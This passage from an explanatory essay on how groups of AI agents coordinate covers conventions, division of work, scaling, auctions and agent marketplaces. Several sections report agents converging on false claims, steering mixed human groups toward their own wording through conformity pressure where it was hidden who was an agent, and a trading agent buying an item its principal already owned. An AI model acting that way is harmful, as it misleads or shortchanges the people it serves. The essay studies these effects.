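Difficulty with counting may limit the agents too. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gave six models the same prompt and found that they followed a clear majority, such as 75 to 25, however long the list was. Some became less reliable, but only when the majority was narrow and the list was long. When Itkin added a sentence to GPT-4o's prompt stating how many agents supported each option, the model's β stopped falling as the group grew, so the limit disappeared.

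Itkin concludes that the limit comes from how well a model detects a weak majority. But GPT-4o also did well on long lists when Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues had found that list length made little difference to simple counting. It seems that the model can count the list but does not do so carefully when asked to choose a side. Under either explanation, the remedy is to give the model the tally.

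The two studies also define a group's size limit differently. Itkin treats a group as able to agree whenever β is above 1, which gives higher limits, such as about 900 agents for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek, β stayed at about 1.9 at every group size, which Itkin counts as having no limit. By De Marzo and colleagues' stricter standard, groups using DeepSeek would struggle to become unanimous beyond about 45 agents, although about 97 per cent of the agents would still agree. That is enough for many purposes. If 97 per cent of agents save their files in one format, for example, the others have a strong reason to convert theirs.

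Someone or something has to compile a tally, or a list like De Marzo and colleagues'. Baronchelli classes anything that tells every member how popular each option is as a form of central institution. On that view, Ashery and colleagues' agents agreed spontaneously, but De Marzo and colleagues' agents did not entirely, because a program compiled the list for them. Whoever compiles such a list gives no orders, but could tip an even split by leaving out a few names.

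### When the options are not equal

These experiments show that agents can agree on one of several equally good options, which is useful for file formats, names and meeting places. They are weak evidence about cooperation, where agents may have to give something up. In the prisoner's dilemma, following the majority spreads whatever most players are already doing, even if that is defection. At the loading dock, thirty drivers who followed the majority would all arrive at the same time.

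The results change when the options are even slightly less arbitrary. When De Marzo and colleagues named the two opinions "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted, even though the researchers kept swapping the labels to cancel the preference. The experiment also left out competing interests. An agent whose principal needs format A would have to choose between serving that principal and joining a majority for B, and the results don't show which it would do.

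When a choice has a right answer, following the majority can be harmful. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* quotes De Marzo's warning that conformity alone can lead agents into a stable state nobody intended, even when each agent behaves as intended. According to AlphaGalileo, his team has since observed such groups agreeing completely on wrong decisions.

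The standard mathematical model of how beliefs spread would not predict this, because it assumes that people repeatedly move toward the average of their own belief and their neighbours' beliefs. A group therefore never leaves its starting range and, if influence is balanced, ends at its starting average. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested the model on eight small AI models by having each one state how likely a claim was, showing it another agent's estimate and asking again. When the two estimates were far apart, between 5 and 24 per cent of the revisions, depending on the AI model, moved away from the other agent's estimate, which averaging cannot produce.

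He then ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. An averaging rule predicted single revisions fairly well but got the groups' final estimates wrong. Groups using Gemma 3 4B ended up 79 per cent confident on average in false claims, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, whereas groups using Llama 3.1 8B ended up 14 per cent confident. Each model shifted its estimates slightly in a particular direction at every exchange, and these shifts added up. Much larger models may behave differently, since those tested had at most 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

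Committed agents also affected beliefs differently. Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 using rules fitted to the models' answers, and made up to 10 per cent of each group hold firmly to the truth. These committed agents moved the group's average belief by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they often prevented agreement. With Llama 3.1, the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 100 per cent to none. Stubborn agents can overturn an arbitrary choice of letter because the others lose nothing by switching, but they have less success with a claim on which the model already leans one way.

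Dhayalkar found that the pattern of links between agents explained almost nothing about where a group ended up. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found that it mattered a good deal. Their agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. Groups converged more easily when agents had many links to those who disagreed with them, and could stay divided when agents were linked mostly to those who shared their view. The two findings are compatible because Dhayalkar varied how well connected the network was, while Cau and colleagues varied whether its links joined agents who disagreed.

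### Groups of people and agents

Most agents will work in groups that include people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 in which the share of agents ranged from none to 75 per cent. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same tangram, an abstract figure built from geometric pieces. Partners then saw each other's description and a score for how closely the descriptions matched in meaning. Nobody knew whether a partner was a person or an agent. The table shows how similar each group's descriptions were at the end, where 1 means identical in meaning, and whether people or agents had moved further toward the other's way of describing the figure.

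| Share of agents | Similarity at the end | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, though this could be chance |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.73 | People |

A few agents helped people agree, a moderate number hindered agreement, and a large majority restored it, but with the group describing things the way the agents did. The final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" when 12.5 per cent of the group were agents, but listed triangles and squares when 75 per cent were. The average score for how much a description likened the figure to something in the real world fell from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a loss for the people in the group, because earlier research suggests that a label like "rabbit" is easier to remember and reuse than a list of shapes.

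People in the group with 75 per cent agents also agreed less with the description they had ended up using. They were more inclined to say that AI had led the group, although this difference could be chance. In the other groups, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. With 75 per cent agents, they were more willing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to pressure to conform, since by then the agents' wording had become the group's norm. They argue that systems which hide who is an agent take away people's chance to resist.

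The agents had two advantages. They described the figure in similar ways from the start because they ran on the same model, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. When the researchers told the agents in a group that was one third agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 10 per cent, but the agents had more influence on the ideas behind the final description. With a smaller model that could not keep its wording steady, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73 and the agents' influence fell.

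The overall pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The comparisons at 12.5 per cent agents come from a single group with three agents, and those at 75 per cent from a single group with six people. One group of 24 may agree more than another for reasons unrelated to its share of agents. All the agents also came from one family of models. The change in content is more convincing than the exact shares at which agreement rose and fell, because it was so large.

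### Which model leads

Steadiness also seems to determine which model prevails in a group that includes several. In Minegishi, Feng and colleagues' *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), 24 agents played a version of the naming game with three meaningless five-letter labels. A large, a medium and a small model from the same family ran eight agents each. Every agent started with 20 copies of its own model's label in memory, and each time it listened, the label it heard replaced the oldest one. The prompt didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreeing.

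The strongest model's label won most often in all seven families tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. In groups of 12 larger and 12 smaller agents, the larger model's label won in 67 to 83 per cent of trials, depending on the family. The labels were random strings, so differences in their quality cannot explain the result.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how each model uses its memory. Suppose 12 of the 20 labels in an agent's memory are the same. An agent that matched its memory would use that label 60 per cent of the time, but larger models use the most common label more often than that. They therefore keep repeating their own label even as they encounter others, and smaller models, whose choices are less tied to the most common label in memory, gradually move toward it. The researchers suspect this happens because larger models are better at picking up patterns in their prompts,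 but they have not tested that directly.

If the result carries over to working systems, adding one much stronger model to a group may spread that model's naming and formatting habits to all the others, whether or not those habits suit the task. Mixing models of similar strength would make this less likely. When Minegishi and colleagues combined three models of nearly equal size from different families, the group adopted each model's label in 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the trials, which is close to chance.

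## How do agents divide work without a manager?

Dividing up work requires agents to make different choices, unlike agreeing on a file format, where they all make the same one. If ten agents have ten files to check, the worst outcome is that all ten check the first file. Copies of one model are prone to this because they tend to make the same choices. A manager could assign the files. Without one, an agent can offer tasks to the others and see which ones accept, or it can look at what the others have already done and do something else.

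### Tasks offered for bids

In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith described the contract net, a procedure that lets computers on a network hand tasks to one another. Suppose agent A has 90 Portuguese invoices to translate by noon, more than it can finish alone. It announces the task, the skills required, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Each agent that receives the announcement compares the task with any others on offer and decides whether to bid. Agent B offers to finish by 11:30. Agent C offers to finish by 11:00 but has made more mistakes in the past. Agent D is busy and doesn't reply. A chooses B and sends it the invoices, and B reports back when it has finished. If B finds the job too big, it can announce 40 of the invoices as a new task and award them to agent E.

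A is in charge of this task only. An hour later B may have work to give out, and A may bid for it. The procedure also uses the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought a central office would miss, since D knows it is busy and doesn't have to tell anyone in advance. If bids include a price, the arrangement is a market.

One weakness is that agents award jobs one at a time. Suppose B and C each have room for one more job. The first job announced would take B one hour and C two, so B wins it. The second would take B one hour and C six, but B is now full, so C does it. The two jobs take seven hours of work. A manager who could see both in advance would have given the first to C and the second to B, which would have taken three.

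Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, use a modern version to divide computing power among about 10,000 research agents. A person called the mayor announces a topic, a budget and a time limit. A few hundred lead agents each decide whether to propose a project or to decline and explain why. Three AI judges score every proposal, one on method, one on value and one on boldness, and the best proposals receive computing time.

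The mayor asked for better ways to train language models but did not say which to try. One group reported a small gain from growing a model out of a smaller, already trained one, but did not settle whether the small model's training should count toward the total computing. A group with no stake in that result then proposed to repeat the work with that training counted. It reported reaching the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing, though other groups that tested the claim disagree. Asaria and colleagues suspect that a central planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting was the weak point, but they have not yet compared their system with one. Bidding replaces managers only between projects in their system, since each lead agent that wins a grant directs about a hundred others.

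Bidding may also attract too many bids. A scientist can spend weeks on a grant proposal, which limits how many are submitted, but an agent can write one with little effort. One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred, and Asaria and colleagues are considering application fees and a limit on proposals from each group.

### Traces in a shared workspace

Agents can also divide work by responding to what others have already done, without offering tasks to anyone. Termites build mounds by adding soil where other termites have left some, and no termite needs a plan of the mound. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this stigmergy in 1959. People do something similar when they cross items off a shared shopping list.

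*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) gave small teams of identical agents a workspace of this kind. Each agent first claims a numbered slot by creating a folder with that number. The computer lets only one agent create each folder, so two agents cannot claim the same slot. The agent then reads what the others have claimed and writes down a different approach. As it works, it adds its results and failures to a log that agents can extend but are not meant to rewrite. It should adopt a teammate's approach only when that approach has clearly scored better, and even then should keep some variation of its own.

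In one run, three agents wrote a program to pack polyominoes, which are shapes made of joined squares like the pieces in Tetris, into as small a rectangle as possible. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most filled squares, but its own version was too slow to help. A teammate read the suggestion in the log, rebuilt it without looking at the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. Another teammate then gave extra credit for touching the walls of the box. The program scored 0.945 out of 1, which beat the previous record of 0.894. That was the highest score among 20 teams of three, while the best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883.

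Sharing helps because different agents can be quick at different stages. Suppose one agent would need 2 hours for the first stage of a task and 8 for the second, while another would need 7 and 3. Working alone, each takes 10 hours. If they share results, they finish the first stage after 2 hours and the second 3 hours later, so they take 5 hours in total. In general, if agent i needs time X(i, j) for stage j, the times to finish are

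alone: the smallest, over all agents i, of X(i, 1) + X(i, 2) + … + X(i, m)

sharing: the smallest X(i, 1) + the smallest X(i, 2) + … + the smallest X(i, m).

Sharing breakthroughs can never make a search take longer, as long as agents can pass them on without losing time and recognise them when they see them. The packing program had a scorer that agents could consult at any time. Many of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, offer no such feedback, and the official check comes only at the end. Teams of two solved 61 per cent of these tasks, while two agents working separately solved 62 per cent, counting a task as solved if either succeeded. Agents can also lose the benefit of sharing by copying each other too eagerly, since five agents that all pursue the same idea may search no faster than one.

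### Forty-five agents look for flaws

Anthropic tried a larger group on a task that is easy to split. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Independent agents, each sent to a different part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

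The group found more than ten times as many flaws, mostly because it used more tokens and searched in more places. It used about four times as many tokens, so its advantage per token was about threefold, at roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw compared with 310,000. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core folders, and about half of the group's flaws came from elsewhere. Within the core folders, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

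The group's agents organised themselves, building their own tools, specialising in particular kinds of flaw and moving to wherever they expected to find more. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so together the searches found 275. But we can't tell from this experiment how much the agents gained from talking and how much from choosing where to look. A fairer comparison would let independent agents choose where to look too. The model also made a large difference, since a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

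### Eighty agents build a game

An agent that changes part of a program can break what others have written, whereas an agent that misses a flaw doesn't disrupt anyone else's search. In Anthropic's game-building test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a fantasy game playable in a web browser. Agents submitted changes to a shared program, and each change took effect once an agent merged it.

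The share of changes that agents merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply with the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on these two models submitted 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding one another's files, and the typical one wrote most of every file it worked on. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of what they submitted.

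Anthropic also tried telling the agents which teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play-testers, but this made as little difference as naming a chief executive. The games were confusing and hard to learn, and did not run at a speed people could follow. Anthropic thinks the models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction. If so, the test shows little about whether managers help, because putting an agent in charge does not improve its taste.

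The coding software company Cursor had more success with a more structured group. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents acting as planners, workers and judges spent a week building a web browser that Cursor's chief executive said "kind of works". The planners may explain some of this success, but a browser is also easier to check than a game, because agents can see whether a page displays correctly but can't see whether a quest is fun.

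### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Mathematical proofs are easier still to check, because a computer can verify every step. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years, and the answer set off a dispute over credit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

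People made the large decisions. They chose the problems and sorted the agents into groups whose members could talk only to one another. They gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so that some tried to prove that the fluid always moves smoothly and others that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof received this help.

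Within the groups, the agents developed the mathematics and chose what to tell one another. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how they split up the proof or whether some agents led others. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, which suggests they did a lot of work between messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. That seems right, because people controlled the effort as a whole, whatever freedom the agents had within their groups.

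Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

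Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, thinks the model mattered far more than the number of agents. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. Brown had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because of the expense.

### What ten times as many agents buy

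Economists describe the effect of adding workers with an exponent, λ, called the "stepping on toes" parameter because it falls as workers get in one another's way. If one agent does one unit of work per hour, N agents do N^λ units. Ten agents therefore work ten times as fast as one when λ is 1, and no faster than one when λ is 0. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI quotes him as saying this is very much in line with estimates for human teams.

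If λ is 0.6, ten agents work about 4 times as fast as one (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so a job that would take one agent 100 hours takes ten agents about 25. Together they spend about 250 hours of agent time, two and a half times what one agent would need. The table shows how many times as fast as a single agent a group would work.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
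| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 |

If λ were still 0.6 among thousands of agents, which is a guess, 1,000 agents would have needed about 350 hours (two weeks) for the Navier–Stokes proof instead of 88 hours (four days), at about 40 per cent of the cost.

On this view, extra agents mainly save time. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, reported by Understanding AI, also suggest this. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. Groups of 100 were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

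Park and colleagues found an exception in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. In one game, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all 64 attempts when working alone, but teams of five won 65 per cent of the time. A single agent with five times the usual allowance of moves did far worse than the teams. Across all 25 games, teams of five won 8 per cent of the time, and it took 33 independent agents to match them. However, the wins came from only four games, and newer models do well on these games without a team.

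The value of λ is not fixed either. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, workers or ways to divide and combine their work. Better ways to organise agents could therefore raise λ.

The formula also leaves out groups that get worse as they grow. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents work on technical problems for 12 hours with a shared forum. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, scores fell as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the result from one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. The researchers ran each of the large team sizes at most five times. The forum's index also showed members of the largest teams only new and unread posts, which may explain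 part of the decline.

One explanation is that several separate teams get more chances to be lucky than one large team. On one task, a lone agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above it. The best of 100 lone agents should score about 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8, or 82, and the best of ten teams about 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5, or 92. One team of 100 has only one attempt, so its expected score is just its own average. On 9 of 12 tasks, this reasoning correctly predicted whether ten teams would beat 100 lone agents.

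### With a manager and without one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams that had the same total computing budget. In the central teams, one agent assigned work to the others and combined their results. In the decentralised teams, all the agents debated in rounds until they agreed. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on five of the six sets of tasks.

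| Task | One agent | Central team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 49 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 33 |

The type of task mattered much more than whether the team had a manager. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft, a building game, can take as few as three steps, which have to happen in order. A team with a manager used separate agents to look up the recipe, check the supplies and craft the object, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Messages between the agents used up computing that they needed for thinking.

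Kim and colleagues also tested teams whose members never communicated, and these usually did worst. But the program that collected their answers joined them together without removing errors. Independent agents do much better when a checker picks the best answer, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Park and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues replaced the teams' forum with one manager agent that assigned all the work. On three tasks, these teams scored below both leaderless teams and independent agents. The workers had to wait for the manager and could not hear from one another. This is strong evidence against making a manager the workers' only source of information, but weaker evidence against having a manager at all, because the teams also lost their forum.

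A lead can improve results but slow the work down. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), coding teams with a lead scored higher than a single agent but took about three and a half times as long when the lead waited for the workers to finish. When the lead kept working and the team had only minimal guidance, it took 1.4 times as long but scored about 6 points lower than a team whose lead waited.

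### Which tasks suit which arrangement?

Many tasks need only one agent. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time, although office work was an exception. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team that used two to three times as much computing only matched a single agent on simulated household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away. As models improve, single agents will be enough for more tasks.

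Independent attempts suit tasks where a checker can pick the best attempt but agents cannot measure their progress. They also suit small budgets. When Park and colleagues split one agent's usual allowance of moves among five teammates, the team did worse than the single agent.

A shared workspace suits long searches with a score that agents can check as they go, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. Several small teams seem better than one large one. Even on these tasks, the gain over a single agent varies. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team made one program 2.13 times as fast for $300, while a single agent with the same budget made it 1.65 times as fast. On another program, the team and the single agent had similar results after spending $200 each.

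Bidding should suit separate jobs that need different skills, especially when only the agents know how busy they are. The case for bidding rests more on argument than experiment, because Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared it with a planner or a shared workspace.

A lead is most useful when agents serve different people and have to share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent, and the group shared one overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, whereas a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent. Larger groups also had more idle agents. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of 4 to 10 per cent in groups of 16. When a lead was added to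 rank jobs by value, groups of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent, but groups of 16 did not.

A clear rule can sometimes replace a lead. In another test, four agents each had a software fix to merge before a deadline, without enough time for all four. On their own, agents running on Opus 5 achieved 81 per cent of the possible value. With a lead and a list of priorities, they achieved 97 per cent, and they did about as well with the list alone. However, the list came from the release manager rather than from agreement among the agents.

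## Can markets and bargaining coordinate agents that serve different people?

The four agents with software fixes did well because one release manager had ranked the fixes for them. Agents that serve different people often have no ranking that all those people would accept. A hospital and a film studio may want the same computers tonight, and the studio may not agree that scans matter more than special effects. A price can determine who gets the computers even if the two never agree on that. Each side compares the price with what the computers are worth to it and buys less as the price rises, as Hayek's users of tin did.

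### An auction of computing time

Suppose a data centre has four spare hours tonight, and three agents want them. Each agent's principal has less use for each further hour.

| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation firm | £50 | £30 | £10 |
| Weather forecaster | £40 | £25 | £15 |
| Student | £35 | £12 | £5 |

The data centre raises the price a pound at a time until the agents ask for only four hours between them. Each agent asks for every hour that is worth more to its principal than the price. They ask for eight hours at £5, five at £15 and four at £25, so the auction stops at £25. The translation firm gets two hours and the others get one each. Those hours are worth £155 in total, and no other division is worth more.

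An agent can sometimes do better by understating what it wants. With honest bids, the translation firm pays £50 for two hours worth £80 to it, a gain of £30. If its agent asks for only one hour from the start, the price stops at £15 and the firm gains £35. The other hour goes to the forecaster, who values it £5 less than the firm does.

The economist William Vickrey devised a rule that removes this temptation by charging each bidder what its presence costs the others. Without the translation firm, the forecaster would get three hours and the student one, worth £115 in total. When the firm takes part, the hours they get are worth £75. The firm therefore pays the £40 difference for its two hours. Its net gain is also £40, which is more than it could get by asking for only one hour.

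### Paying for quiet

Noise has no price because there is no market for quiet. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the people affected can still reach an efficient outcome by themselves if bargaining is easy enough.

Suppose a bar would earn an extra £300 by playing live music until midnight on Saturday. Four neighbours would lose sleep, which they value at £90, £60, £30 and £20, or £200 in total. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bar can pay each of them slightly more than their loss and still profit. If the bar has a right to make noise, the neighbours would have to offer it more than £300 to stop, but quiet is worth only £200 to them, so the band still plays. If the bar stood to gain only £150, the street would be quiet whichever side held the right. The initial right determines who would have to pay, but the music goes ahead only if it is worth more than the quiet.

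But bargaining takes time. If each deal uses up £30 worth of people's time, four deals cost £120, more than the £100 the music would add overall. Towns therefore tend to set one rule for everyone, such as no live music after eleven.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposed that agents could make such deals cheap for millions of people. Each person would have an agent that knew their preferences in detail. A delivery lorry's agent might find a high charge for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pay the residents or take another route. A neighbour in labour could drive through without paying. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to cut the costs of trading dramatically. Obadia (2026) set out a programme at ARIA, a British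 research funding agency, on agents that negotiate for people.

If agents cut the cost of negotiating each deal on the bar's street from £30 to a few pence, negotiation would no longer use up the £100 gain, but four difficulties would remain.

The outcome of bargaining can depend on who holds the right at the start. Coase's result assumes that people value quiet equally whether they are buying or selling it, but Krier acknowledges that people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose the neighbours would want £350 to give up their quiet but would pay only £200 to obtain it, and the bar values playing music at an amount in between. The street then stays quiet if the neighbours start with the right, and has music if the bar does. Bargaining cannot decide who starts with the right, so Krier would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic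 politics.

Bargaining also depends on ability to pay. A nurse who works early shifts may need sleep more than anyone else in the street but have only £20 to spare, so the nurse's agent can offer no more than that. Krier suggests public vouchers for agents, and equal votes instead of bids on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. A voucher would give the nurse a skilled negotiator but no more money to bid with. Krier also suggests a basic allowance that people could spend as they liked, which would help more because the nurse could bid with it.

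Holdouts can block a deal that needs all four neighbours, as they could at the loading dock. Each neighbour can demand the whole £100 gain on top of their own loss. If two of them do so, the bar would have to pay £400, and the deal fails. Krier proposes that the neighbours make a single joint offer, and that people who keep naming very high prices pay a percentage of whatever they claim. At 10 per cent, a neighbour who loses £90 but claims £190 pays a £19 fee, £10 more than on an honest claim, so bluffing is worthwhile only if it has more than a one in ten chance of succeeding. But nobody can tell who is bluffing, so a light sleeper who really would lose £190 would pay the same fee.

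The hardest problem is false reports. Under Krier's joint offer, each neighbour privately states the least they would accept, and everyone receives the same price if the deal goes through. Krier reasons that nobody would then gain by exaggerating, but the bar's neighbours are a counterexample. The common price has to be at least £90 to satisfy the lightest sleeper. Four payments of £90 come to £360, which is more than the bar can afford, so it refuses a deal that would have left everyone better off. If the bar could afford more, the lightest sleeper could raise the payment by exaggerating. Paying each neighbour the loss they report would cost only £200 if the reports were true, but then all four would have a reason to exaggerate.

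Vickrey's rule would keep everyone honest here too, but someone else would have to supply £400. The bar would pay £200, the total of the neighbours' losses. The four neighbours would receive £600, because each would get their own loss plus the £100 that their consent makes possible. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem is general. When a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and either might turn out to value the thing more, no voluntary bargaining rule can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money.

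Faster agents do not remove this obstacle, because people would still hide information even if negotiating took no time or effort. Agents could still make many deals that now never happen. For example, a bar that stood to gain £3,000 could pay all four neighbours generously without knowing their exact losses. Krier also keeps a role for the state, which would enforce contracts and forbid things that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a deadly virus.

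### Sealed markets and open ones

Krier's bargaining agents would need somewhere to trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another. It classifies these economies by whether someone designed them or they grew without a design, and by how easily they and the human economy affect each other. For example, a laboratory market with play money is almost sealed off from the human economy, while a market where agents spend people's savings in ordinary shops is open to it.

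Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, open agent economy to emerge by accident unless people act to prevent it. Its crises could then spread to the human economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, share prices suddenly collapsed, and automated trading programs are the main suspected cause. A completely sealed market would be useless, though, because agents eventually have to buy things that people want. As a compromise, they propose a separate currency for agents, with supervised exchange into ordinary money. No single company could bring this about, because the economy's openness depends on what everyone else allows their agents to do.

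A separate currency would also make it possible to give everyone the same budget, an idea that comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time, data and places in a queue. If two agents wanted the same holiday flat, one could give way in return for currency and spend it on something its user cared about more. The aim is for nobody to prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. With equal budgets and the same prices, anyone who did could have bought those things instead.

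In the computing auction, equal budgets would give the student as much to spend as the translation firm but, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, would not make their agents equally good at bidding. An agent clever enough to ask for one hour when it wanted two would still get a better price. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would need another way to take part.

### What happens when agents trade

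Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much the agent matters, using a market in real second-hand goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend, which posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard that the buyer already owned. The employees then brought in the goods they had sold.

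Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, including the one that counted, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer bought the same broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

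People with weaker agents did worse but showed little sign of noticing. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split could be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus.

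Even so, the result casts some doubt on Krier's expectation that people will quickly identify bad agents and abandon them, because someone whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't find out that another agent would have sold it for $65.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Customers wanted particular dishes or repairs, along with extras such as parking. An order was worth twice its average price if it included everything the customer wanted, and nothing otherwise. If a meal usually costs $12, a complete order is worth $24, so a customer who gets it for $10 gains $14. A customer who pays $10 and finds no parking loses the $10.

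When the market gave each agent the three best matches, customers' total gain came close to the maximum with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When agents had to search for themselves, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced that gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Every model did so at least 60 per cent of the time, and Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business selling to such agents gains more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices. Newer models may be more likely to wait and compare offers. The market could also hold all offers until a deadline, so that replying faster gave no advantage.

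Competition also fails to guide anyone if sellers don't change their prices. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a lakeside town in Nepal with 100 agents and 762 businesses. It compared runs with one tourist arriving every two hours to runs with six arriving every hour. The table shows how the busy town differed from the quiet one.

| | Busy town compared with quiet town |
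|---|---|
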